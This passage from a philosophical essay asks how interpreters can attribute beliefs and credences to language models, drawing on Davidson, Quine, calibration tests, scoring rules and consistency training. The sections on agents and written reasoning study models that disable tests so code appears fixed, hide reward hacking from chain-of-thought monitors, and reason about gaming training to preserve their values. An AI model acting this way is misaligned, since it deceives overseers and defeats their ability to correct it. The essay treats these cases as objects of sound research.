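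Where an interpreter draws it can create an inconsistency or remove one. Take the four answers about bats from the start, which were a flat "no", a line in a bedtime story, and the figures of 70% and 50%:

| Subject | Where the four answers come from | What the interpreter has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The network | One subject | All the differences between them |
| The trained character | One character, who also tells stories | The percentages, and how they fit with the "no" |
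| The conversation | Four subjects with one answer each | Nothing |

If an interpreter treats each conversation with a language model as a separate subject, conflicting answers in different conversations never count as a contradiction. This satisfies Davidson's principle of coherence too easily, and leaves so little behaviour for each subject that almost any set of beliefs would fit.

A better reason to choose a subject is that attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it will do next. The best choice may therefore vary with the belief. If a model says in nearly every conversation that bats are mammals, we can attribute that belief to the trained character without predicting any worse. If a user mentions that her sister is allergic to nuts, only that conversation contains anything that could count as believing it, unless the software saves the fact for later.

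### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences mean nothing, because words get their meaning on a particular occasion from the speaker's intentions and models have no intentions of the right kind. Interpreters usually assume instead that a model's sentences mean what they would mean if a person wrote them.

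One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this because she sees something in the window and thinks it is the flying animal. It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see that, so they assume she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention made the sentence about an animal, even though her listeners understood it differently. If a model wrote the same sentence without any intention, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words with only one current meaning, because those words could have meant something else and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another.

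They accept that a speaker's intentions and beliefs about words can be implicit, but think the way models work rules out even implicit ones. The software that divides text into tokens gives "bat" the same code whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words. And because a model picks tokens partly at random, it may give conflicting answers to the same question, whereas Sita only chooses between different ways of saying what she thinks.

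The point about codes applies only to the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the network updates the numbers for a token using the tokens before it. After "the cricketer picked up his", the numbers for "bat" can soon differ from those it would have in a sentence about caves. The numbers can therefore contain the information that was supposedly missing, though this doesn't show that the model intends anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of such numbers can be interpreted in endless ways. Quine's proxy functions raise the same difficulty about Sita's concepts, so the difficulty can't be a reason to deny meaning to models in particular.

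Other philosophers doubt that meaning depends this much on the speaker's intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who knows nothing about Peano except what she read on an unreliable website, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think models could refer to things in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, citing Saul Kripke, that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, they aren't referring to the emperor when they use it for the aardvark.

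In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that a model passes on meaning without having beliefs or intentions, as a photocopier does. They first defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A simple program that swaps names in human sentences could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is still meaningful because its words and grammar come from text that people meant.

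New names are a more serious problem for the photocopier view. Suppose a model invents a board game, calls it Tarvik and explains the rules. No earlier text used "Tarvik" for that game, so the model can't have copied what the name refers to. The obvious explanation is that it intended to name the game. According to interpretivism, if that explains the model's behaviour well, the model really did have that intention. A defender of the photocopier view could say that "Tarvik" refers to the game only once a user adopts the name, but that is less convincing if two copies of the model play the game together and no person reads the exchange.

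*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes the middle position that a model's names are not connected to the chains of human use that Kripke described, but its outputs can still be true or false. Even if the outputs had no meaning, they could be evidence of something, as smoke is evidence of fire, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge by reading them. But an interpreter couldn't then use Davidson's method, which depends on finding sentences that the model holds true, because none of its sentences could be true.

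### A full mind, or a single desire

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues in a few steps from ChatGPT's outputs to the conclusion that it has a complete mind. They say that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a thinker and speaker "on par with humans".

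Cappelen and Dever deal well with the objection that models make strange mistakes. Children give irrelevant answers and consult imaginary friends, and nobody infers that they have no minds. The argument's weak point is its first step, because to say that ChatGPT "understands" and "answers" is already to describe it as a thinker, which is what their opponents dispute. They reply that we start by describing people this way too, without first examining their brains or settling on a theory of the mind. But Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, would also seem to understand and answer. To deny that Block's machine has a mind, they would have to appeal to how it works, but they say that the details of how ChatGPT works don't matter to their argument.

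Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also sets inner workings aside but reaches a much narrower conclusion. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish could have predicted all this only by supposing that it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very stable, but he thinks models have millions of such beliefs.

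Frankish doesn't think chatbots want to inform anyone. In his view, people want to inform others because they have needs and depend on each other, and a model has no needs. We can make sense of a chess computer's moves by supposing only that it wants to play chess. Frankish suggests that a chatbot similarly wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which each reply should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On his account, the model never asserts anything and only makes moves in the game.

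This makes sense of the answers about bats. The "no" is evidence of a belief because truth was one of the rules when the model gave it. The bedtime story isn't, because the request for it suspended that rule. But it is hard to know which rules a model is following. A model whose rule was to win approval rather than to be truthful would give most of the same replies. Its replies would differ only where people approve of something false, and an interpreter who believed the same falsehood wouldn't notice.

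Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether models have beliefs and desires. They think the most serious threat to the view that models do is that small changes to a prompt can change the answer, and they suggest two replies. The first is that every session creates a different agent, so a model writing poetry and the same model playing chess have different goals. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, is behind every session, and the model often says things it doesn't believe. The same transcripts can therefore fit either sincere answers from different agents or answers from one agent that often lies.

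### Quasi-beliefs

Disputes like these can derail a practical conversation about whether a model has noticed that a deadline has moved. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid this. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable as believing it, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". Interpretivists define belief in exactly this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word. He admits that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

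The prefix "quasi-" lets people who disagree about machine minds use the same vocabulary. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. The prefix also answers this objection, since a quasi-belief need not be a mental state.

Attributing quasi-beliefs still depends on the interpreter's standards, because the interpretation scheme has to be "appropriate". In the bats case, the model quasi-believes that bats can see if the scheme relies on its direct answers, but that they are blind if the scheme relies on its unguarded remarks. To decide which scheme is appropriate, we would need something like the principles of Davidson, Grandy or Lewis, who disagree with one another.

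Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too fragile to be useful if one instruction to play a villain can reverse them. Chalmers could reply that a good interpretation scheme wouldn't count a villain's lines as evidence of the model's quasi-beliefs, just as we don't count an actor's lines as evidence of what the actor believes. But an instruction to be a helpful assistant also gives the model a part to play. Counting the assistant's answers but not the villain's therefore requires a reason, such as evidence that the assistant's answers predict more of what the model does elsewhere.

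### A speaker who already uses our words

Quine's field linguist had to work out every translation and knew that "Gavagai" might mean something unexpected. With a language model, the interpreter simply takes "bat" to mean bat. This is also a translation, but it is so natural that we rarely think to test it, and if the model groups things differently than we do, we may never notice.

Sharing a language also changes what agreement shows. In Davidson's triangulation, the speaker and the interpreter both respond to the same object, such as a rabbit. A text-only model that agrees with us that bats can see has never perceived a bat, and the cause we share with it is often something people wrote. Its agreement could therefore show that it has learned about bats, or only how people write about them. Learning how people write about bats can also be a way of learning about bats, since people learn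 most of what they know about them from others.

A second difference is that developers train models to give answers that people approve of. Nobody had coached Quine's speakers to satisfy a visiting linguist. If they gave sensible, consistent answers, that was good evidence that they had a stable set of beliefs. In probability theory, the strength of such evidence is a ratio:

P(sensible answers, if the system has stable beliefs) / P(sensible answers, if it doesn't)

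Suppose that uncoached speakers would give sensible answers with a probability of 0.95 if they had stable beliefs and 0.05 if they didn't. Sensible answers would be 19 times as likely with stable beliefs as without them, so they would be strong evidence of stable beliefs. Now suppose that training has rewarded a system for sensible answers until it would give them with a probability of 0.9 even without stable beliefs. Sensible answers are now only about 1.06 times as likely with stable beliefs as without them, so they are almost no evidence of them. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

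One reply is that people learn to look rational too. Parents correct their children, teachers mark exams, and anyone who keeps contradicting themselves loses arguments. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the claim that models only imitate patterns in text. Human learning also involves picking up statistical patterns, and we don't conclude that people understand nothing. This is a good answer to the view that a system trained to sound sensible can't have beliefs, and having beliefs may even be the easiest way to sound sensible about everything.

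But the reply doesn't restore the strength of the evidence. With people, some of the selection comes from the consequences of acting on their beliefs. A child who thinks that a hot stove is cold will burn her hand, however sensible she sounds. We can also observe human behaviour that nobody rewarded. No one taught Nell to stand in full view of the bats and keep quiet, so her doing it is strong evidence of what she thinks they can do. If people had trained her only to say the right things about bats, her answers would be much weaker evidence.

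Developers reward models for human approval, but also for programs that run and for correct answers in mathematics, where sounding right isn't enough, although a model can sometimes pass a test without solving the problem. Outputs are weakest as evidence of a model's beliefs where it was rewarded for approval from people who shared the interpreter's standards. An interpreter can learn more from a consequence of those beliefs that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Potash's comparison of a model's direct estimates with those implied by its answers about a hidden cause may test one, at least until developers train on it.

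### When models act

Language models now work as agents, using programs such as code editors and web browsers. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Goldstein and Levinstein write that behavioural evidence is "much more limited" for language models than for people, which was a fair description of chatbots that only answered questions but fits agents much less well. They themselves describe agents that divide a goal into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

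An interpreter can compare an agent's actions with its words. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug and then builds on the repaired code, its behaviour fits the report. If it instead disables the relevant test, the report looks doubtful. Lewis thought Davidson had neglected this kind of evidence.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about attributing desires to a language agent. The first is that the user sets the agent's goal. This isn't decisive, because employees also take goals from other people and we still attribute desires to them. The second is that each session begins without memories of earlier ones, but this is no longer true of every agent, since some can save notes for later sessions to read. The third, which is more troubling, is that training and instructions from several sources may leave the agent with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified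 set of desires. Zhou and Ackerman found that whether a model had chosen an outcome had almost no effect on how well it worked for that outcome, which is what we might expect from a patchwork.

Agents also give us reason to doubt Frankish's view that a model's only basic desire is to chat. He accepts that people might look like players of the chat game if we had only their words, but we attribute more desires to them because the rest of their behaviour is systematically related to what they say. The same is now partly true of agents. He could extend the game to include editing files and sending emails, but it would then resemble work more than conversation. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that once a role-playing system can send emails, the distinction between acting for itself and merely playing at it "starts to look a little moot". The distinction may not matter to someone predicting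 what an agent will do next, but it does matter if a new prompt could end the role.

### Reasoning in writing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is also text that the model generated, so the interpreter has to ask whether it is sincere and whether it affected the answer or action. The interpreter can't simply assume that it is a record of the model's thinking, which Davidson's interpreter never had for a subject.

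During training, a model might consider giving the answer its developers expect instead of the one its own reasoning favours. It might write that doing so would stop training from removing its honesty, seem to dismiss the idea, and then give the expected answer anyway.

Several explanations would fit this text. The model may want to protect its honesty, in which case its dismissal of the idea doesn't match what it does next. It may want the reward and have found a respectable excuse. It may sincerely reject the idea and then decide, for some other reason, that the expected answer is better. Or it may be repeating a familiar story about an AI in training, and the story has no influence on its answer. A charitable interpreter will favour a reading in which the reasoning and the answer make sense together, but that preference is not evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

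Researchers can test this by changing something that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have taken the written argument as the reason for the answer and missed the hint's influence. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

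Training on the reasoning itself can make it weaker evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. It often wrote in its reasoning that it would do this. When the researchers penalised it for writing this, it kept cheating but learned not to mention it. Its reasoning now met the reader's standard of good conduct because training had selected for that.

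Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, distinguishes reasoning a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely justifies the answer. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. If it has to work through several steps to use the hint, those steps are much more likely to appear in the text.

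In the imagined case, the model does not need to write down the thought about honesty to give the expected answer, so the text alone would be weak evidence that the thought mattered. A better test would be to rerun the model from the same point many times, with and without that passage in its reasoning, and see how often it gave the expected answer. If removing the passage made no difference, the wish to protect its honesty would probably not explain the answer, however clearly the model had expressed it. If it did make a difference, the interpreter would know that the words had an effect, but would still have to decide whether they expressed a desire to stay honest or a role the model had learned to play.

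## Asking a model what it believes and checking for consistency

Most researchers who want to know what a language model believes ask it, then ask again in other ways to see whether the answers agree. There are several methods for doing this, each with its own assumptions about how a believer would answer.

### Direct questions and stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model a question, such as "Are bats blind?", and treat the answer as its opinion. This assumes that the model is sincere and uses "blind" as we do, but it doesn't require the researcher to know anything about bats. However, a researcher might try several prompts, keep the one that produces the most correct answers, and call those answers the model's beliefs. The researcher would then be using their own knowledge to choose which outputs count as beliefs.

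A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident the model is, so researchers also ask for probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed a model its earlier answer and offered ten descriptions of how likely it was to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers decided that "Likely" meant a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The measurement can still be coarse when the model chooses its own number. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities, about 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

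Researchers can check the probabilities a model states by testing its calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives an 80% probability are true. To test this, researchers need to know which claims are true, so they supply the standard of truth. Good calibration doesn't prove that the stated probabilities are the model's own credences, since the model could be imitating a well-calibrated person.

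Bad calibration is also hard to interpret. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game with hidden information in which a model stated its beliefs separately from its moves. Of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence, it was right about only 1. Either the model had confident false beliefs, or its stated confidence measured something other than how strongly it believed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In several models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct.

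### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities don't have to rely on the numbers it writes, but they do need a rule for turning those probabilities into credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street examine several such rules. Suppose that after "Are bats blind?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other words for yes 0.06, "No" 0.24, "Probably" 0.12 and everything else 0.08. The credence then depends on the rule:

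| Rule | Calculation | Credence that bats are blind |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add other words for yes | 0.50 + 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Divide by the total for yes and no | 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) | 0.70 |
| Count "Probably" as a yes too | 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.24) | 0.74 |

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues defend the rule that gives 0.70. They leave out phrases that express confidence so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. Keeling and Street object that "probably" expresses a real attitude to the claim, so there is no good reason to ignore it. But they see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 50% chance of saying "yes".

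Their other objection applies to every rule in the table. "Are bats blind?" and "Is it true that bats are blind?" mean the same thing but can produce different token probabilities, so the researcher has to favour one wording.

Another method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours the more likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model says "No" 80% of the time at temperature 1, it will say "No" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence.

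Someone who is 80% sure that it will rain, and who has to answer yes or no, will normally say yes every time. If a model says yes 80 times in 100, an interpreter who concludes that its credence is 0.8 is assuming that how often it gives an answer matches how confident it is, which isn't true of most people.

### Rewording and negation

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answer depends on the question's meaning or only on its wording, but researchers must decide for themselves which versions mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that two models' estimates were equivalent in 93.8% and 100% of cases after ordinary rewording, but in only 70.8% and 81.3% after the evidence was moved to the front. It is debatable whether this sensitivity to order is a fault, since people also take the order in which someone presents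 evidence as a clue to what matters.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of a set of questions correctly in their original wording and 73.7% after rewording. Many more than 2.6% of the answers could have changed, because some may have gone from wrong to right and offset others that went from right to wrong. The paper therefore also uses a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right.

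If a model's judgement stays the same when a sentence is reworded, that can show the model hasn't just memorised a phrase. It is odd to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested rated such sentences much as people do. The models didn't accept the sentences more readily when researchers rephrased the second half or inserted a remark about another gate. The models had evidently learned that people normally believe what they assert, but this doesn't show whether the models believe what they themselves assert.

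Negation tests check whether the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation add up to 1, so they rely on a rule of probability instead of the researcher's judgment about which sentences mean the same thing. Li and colleagues' results show how much the outcome can depend on the method used to obtain those probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B, the totals averaged 0.74 when they came from token probabilities and 1.05 when the model wrote its probabilities out. The model seems to give "yes" too little probability by the first method and slightly too much by the second, so at least part of the inconsistency comes from the measurement.

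### Bets and scoring rules

People don't always report their credences honestly, so researchers sometimes pay them according to how accurate their reports are. A common payment rule uses the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what turned out to be true. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who reports a probability *x* that bats are blind receives:

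$1 − (1 − *x*)² if bats are blind

$1 − *x*² if they are not

If her real credence is *c*, her expected payment in dollars is:

*c* × [1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *c*) × [1 − *x*²]

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives:

1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*x* − *c*)²

She can change only *x*, and the amount subtracted at the end is smallest when *x* equals *c*. She therefore expects the most money if she reports her real credence. With a credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 75 cents for reporting 0.5 or 0.9. Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration. If it paid *x* dollars when bats are blind and 1 − *x* dollars when they aren't, she would expect 58 cents for reporting 0.7 but 70 cents for reporting 1.

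The rule gives her a reason to be honest only if she wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. The rule also fails if she wants something besides the money. If sounding sure is worth an extra 0.2*x* dollars to her, her best report is *c* + 0.1, so she will say 0.8 when her credence is 0.7.

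Developers can train a model with the Brier score as a reward, which changes its weights whether or not it wants anything. But the score compares the model's reports with the developers' list of facts, so this training can make the reported numbers more accurate without revealing what credences the model had before.

Bets raise the same difficulty if the model has to want to win. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid it by treating a model's stated probabilities as prices and calculating how much an opponent could win for certain per dollar staked. In the bats case, the certain loss of 20 cents on two $1 tickets is 10 cents per dollar. The calculation doesn't require the model to want anything. As they say, it measures the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

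In one study, 15 models each answered 14 questions about a share's return on the next trading day, with every question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit from exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to nearly 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy.

Chance explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical on all five attempts. Adding a remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its answers less consistent. Asking all 14 questions at once made the inconsistency almost disappear. Perhaps the model has coherent opinions that it expresses only when it considers the questions together, or perhaps it makes the numbers fit when the prompt shows how they are related. The totals alone are not enough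 to distinguish these explanations.

### Repairing 70% and 50%

An interpreter who wants a single credence from inconsistent answers has to repair them. In the bats case, the model's 50% for "bats are not blind" implies 50% for "bats are blind", which the interpreter could average with the 70% it gave directly:

(0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.60

Or the interpreter could scale both answers down until they add up to 1:

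0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 0.583

Averaging keeps the difference between the two answers at 0.2, while rescaling keeps their ratio at 7 to 5. Suppose the interpreter also follows a common philosophical proposal and counts a claim as believed when its credence passes a threshold, here 0.59. The model then counts as believing that bats are blind after averaging, but not after rescaling. Its answers are the same in both cases, so whether it counts as having the belief depends on which repair the interpreter chooses.

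Asking for more answers can sometimes give the interpreter a reason to trust one answer over another. Li and colleagues used sets of three labels of which exactly one applied, so coherent credences in the labels had to average one third. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, gave plain statements too much probability but was nearly right on average about negated ones. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities had the opposite problem. If the bats model resembled Jev, the interpreter would have reason to trust the 50% it gave the negated statement and settle on a credence of about 0.5 in the plain one. If it resembled Qwen, the 70% it gave the plain statement would be the better guide.

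Potash compared answers that were less obviously related. In one of his problems, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities satisfy this equation:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The first number in each product is the probability that the Gazette is careful or careless, and the second is the probability of closure in that case. When a model answers each question separately, the total should match its direct estimate of the probability of closure. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 across all problems of this kind.

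Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate answers that changed with the wording from answers that conflicted regardless of it. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from variation in wording, while Gemini's conflicts tended to persist across wordings. An interpreter could reasonably average GLM's answers across wordings, but doing the same for Gemini would only give steadier estimates of two numbers that still conflict.

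Large gaps between a model's two estimates were a useful warning, since they tended to go with larger errors in every model, but they didn't show which estimate was wrong. When the two clearly conflicted, the one worked out in parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash could tell because he had calculated the correct probabilities. Knowing which estimate is more accurate still doesn't settle which one the model believes.

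### Can an attribution of confidence be true?

Keeling and Street take scientists' claims about a model's credences literally and reject two other readings. On the first, "the model is 70% confident that bats are blind" is shorthand for a token probability, but a token probability concerns which word comes next, not bats. On the second, the number is a useful signal that needn't reflect any state of the model. Keeling and Street reply that many of these scientists want models to be honest about their confidence, which makes sense only if the models have some degree of confidence. An engineer who just needs reliable forecasts could still be content with a useful signal.

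If the claims are literal, they are true only if models have credences. Keeling and Street consider this plausible but unproven. The best argument for it is that credences would explain some of models' abilities, such as finding their way around a simulated place described in text. But learned patterns in language might explain the same abilities. An inner state that tracks the truth could also be a desire that happens to be stronger for true claims, rather than a credence. Their most sceptical conclusion is that even if models have credences, scientists' claims about those credences might be generally false, because the methods don't detect them.

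Some studies that ask models for their credences assume that a credence is an inner state that helps cause behaviour. An interpretivist would instead ask whether one set of credences makes sense of everything a model says and does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test relevant to both views. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 60% chance of an infection, but recommends antibiotics mainly for the patients who turn out to have one. Its recommendations would contain information that its stated probabilities lack, so it couldn't be relying on those probabilities alone. The test assumes that a rational agent's choices are related to the truth only through its credences, and this assumption is itself a standard of rationality.

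*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated probability with a hidden degree of belief inferred from many of its other responses. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict those responses. In weak models, it had much less. The researchers assumed that the model had a single degree of belief in each case, as the 60% compromise about bats does. But they tested their assumption by whether it helped predict other answers, whereas the 60% only reconciles the two answers it came from. For an interpretivist, this is good evidence that the best models' stated probabilities describe something real about them. Keeling and Street could still ask whether the inferred belief corresponds to anything that causes the answers.

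### Do coherence norms apply to models?

Answers of 70% and 50% are a fault only if the model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues compare a person who has contradictory beliefs with a toaster. The person is irrational, but the toaster isn't, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model is more like the person or the toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on how it was trained. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. In pretraining, a model's inner states only have to help it predict text. A false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it improved the predictions, so they conclude that these states aren't beliefs. They also see no reason for a model trained only this way to be coherent, since the text it has to predict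 isn't.

Hofweber and colleagues' point fits a theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026). Suppose half of a collection of text comes from an author who says bats are blind and half from an author who denies it. The first author wrote 70% of the passages in a chatty style and 30% of those in a scholarly style. A perfect predictor will give "bats are blind" a probability of 0.7 after a chatty question and 0.3 after a scholarly one. The difference is correct as a prediction about the text, but it is a problem for a user who wants to know about bats, because the answer she gets depends on how she writes.

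Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change which norms apply. If developers reward a model for being truthful, its inner states may acquire the function of being true, and they would then count as beliefs. They add an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that anyone who aims at the truth should have coherent credences. In the bats example, adding the squared errors of the two answers gives a penalty of 0.34 if bats are blind and 0.74 if they aren't. Answers of 60% and 40% would lower these penalties to 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences like this, some coherent set has a lower penalty whatever the facts are.

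The rescaled answers, 58.3% and 41.7%, don't have this advantage, because their penalty is about 0.35 if bats are blind. So in this case the argument favours averaging over rescaling. But it shows only that the model would do better with a credence of 0.60, and gives no reason to think the model already had that credence.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that training on people's ratings may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true. They also say a model's rationality is difficult to test. If a truthful model trained on inconsistent text gives inconsistent answers, this may be because it failed to be coherent or because it successfully learned the text. To distinguish between these explanations, they suggest pretraining models on text whose inconsistency researchers control.

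Hofweber and colleagues first decide whether a model has beliefs and then ask whether it meets the norms of rationality. Davidson would object to this order, since he thought some consistency was part of having beliefs at all.

### Four readings of one answer

Suppose Nell asks a model whether the bats in her barn will mind if she stands in full view. It says they won't, because bats are blind. In a biology quiz, the same model says that bats can see. An interpreter could explain the answer it gave Nell in at least four ways:

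| Reading | Further output that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A false belief | The model plans as if bats can't see in many different tasks, and gives the right answer only to textbook questions |
| A different meaning | It says that bats will notice a lamp, and calls other animals "blind" although it says they can see |
| Different beliefs in different contexts | Its answers about bats fit together in farming conversations and also in quizzes, but the two sets conflict |
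| No belief | Its answer changes with irrelevant details, and it doesn't rely on the answer for anything else |

A researcher can test whether a model means something unusual by a word by asking the same question without it. Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its negation, which might suggest that it gave "not" an unusual meaning. Li and colleagues reworded the negated claims without "not", naming the two remaining labels and asking whether either applied. On average, the mismatch was at least as large with this wording (0.343) as with the original (0.293). It was still 0.278 when they kept only the questions on which nearly all the probability went to yes or no. An unusual meaning of "not" is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

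*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured models' preferences between countries and found that changing the context in which a model was deployed moved its rankings about three times as far as rewording the question did. A regular difference like this supports the view that a model has different beliefs in different contexts. But distinguishing between contexts, like distinguishing between separate conversations, is worthwhile only if it helps to predict new answers.

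A model that changes its answer under pressure may still have had a belief, since people also give up weakly held opinions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how probable a model considers a claim from how well its support for the claim holds up alongside other information. Researchers repeatedly challenged models on claims they considered equally probable. In 83.3% of combinations of model and subject, the model's opinion moved further on average for the less stable claims. A model that gives in after three objections may therefore have had a weak belief. It would be more plausible that the model had no belief if it changed its answer because of an irrelevant remark, such as a user mentioning her coffee.

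These tests won't always rule out all but one reading. If the model says that bats will notice a lamp, the interpreter can conclude either that the model means something unusual by "blind" or that it falsely believes blind animals can sense light. Further questions about blind animals might settle it. If they never do, Davidson would say both readings are acceptable, while a representationalist would want to look inside the model.

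### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency tests. Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts while penalising it whenever an opponent could have made a guaranteed profit by betting against its answers. Its inconsistency about negations almost vanished, but in half of the runs the model either gave everything a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Both patterns pass a consistency test, even though an interpreter can't learn anything about a model's beliefs when it gives every claim a probability of 50%.

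Adding a Brier penalty for wrong answers to known facts made training much more reliable. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse, and accuracy on new facts was about the same as in models trained without the consistency penalty. But the developer now set both standards, choosing which answers had to agree and which facts the model had to get right.

If training directly rewards consistency, that consistency is weak evidence of stable beliefs, since a system without them could learn it too. But Dragonevskiy's model also became more consistent about chains of comparisons, such as which of three mountains is highest, although the penalty didn't cover them. This is better evidence that the training changed more than the answers it targeted, but it doesn't show that the model has beliefs.

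Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their betting measure as a training reward. The AI safety organisation LawZero is developing a system whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities about hidden causes, much like those Potash tests. If that training works, the system's forecasts should be safer to combine. But passing Potash's test would then be little evidence of what the system believed, because training had rewarded consistency. Agreement between its forecasts and its later choices would be better evidence, unless training had rewarded that too.

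## Looking for beliefs inside the model

Developers can train a model to give consistent answers, so an interpreter may want evidence besides its answers. Such evidence is easy to collect from a language model. Researchers can record the numbers the model computes while it reads a sentence about bats, change some of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with Nell. Representationalists have the most reason to look at these numbers, since they think a belief is an inner state.

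The numbers inside a model don't come with descriptions of what they represent, so researchers looking for a belief among them have to decide what would count as one. They usually do this by listing sentences they consider true or choosing a rule they think beliefs obey. They might therefore still project their own standards onto the model, through their choice of labels and criteria instead of their reading of its answers.

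### Training a truth probe

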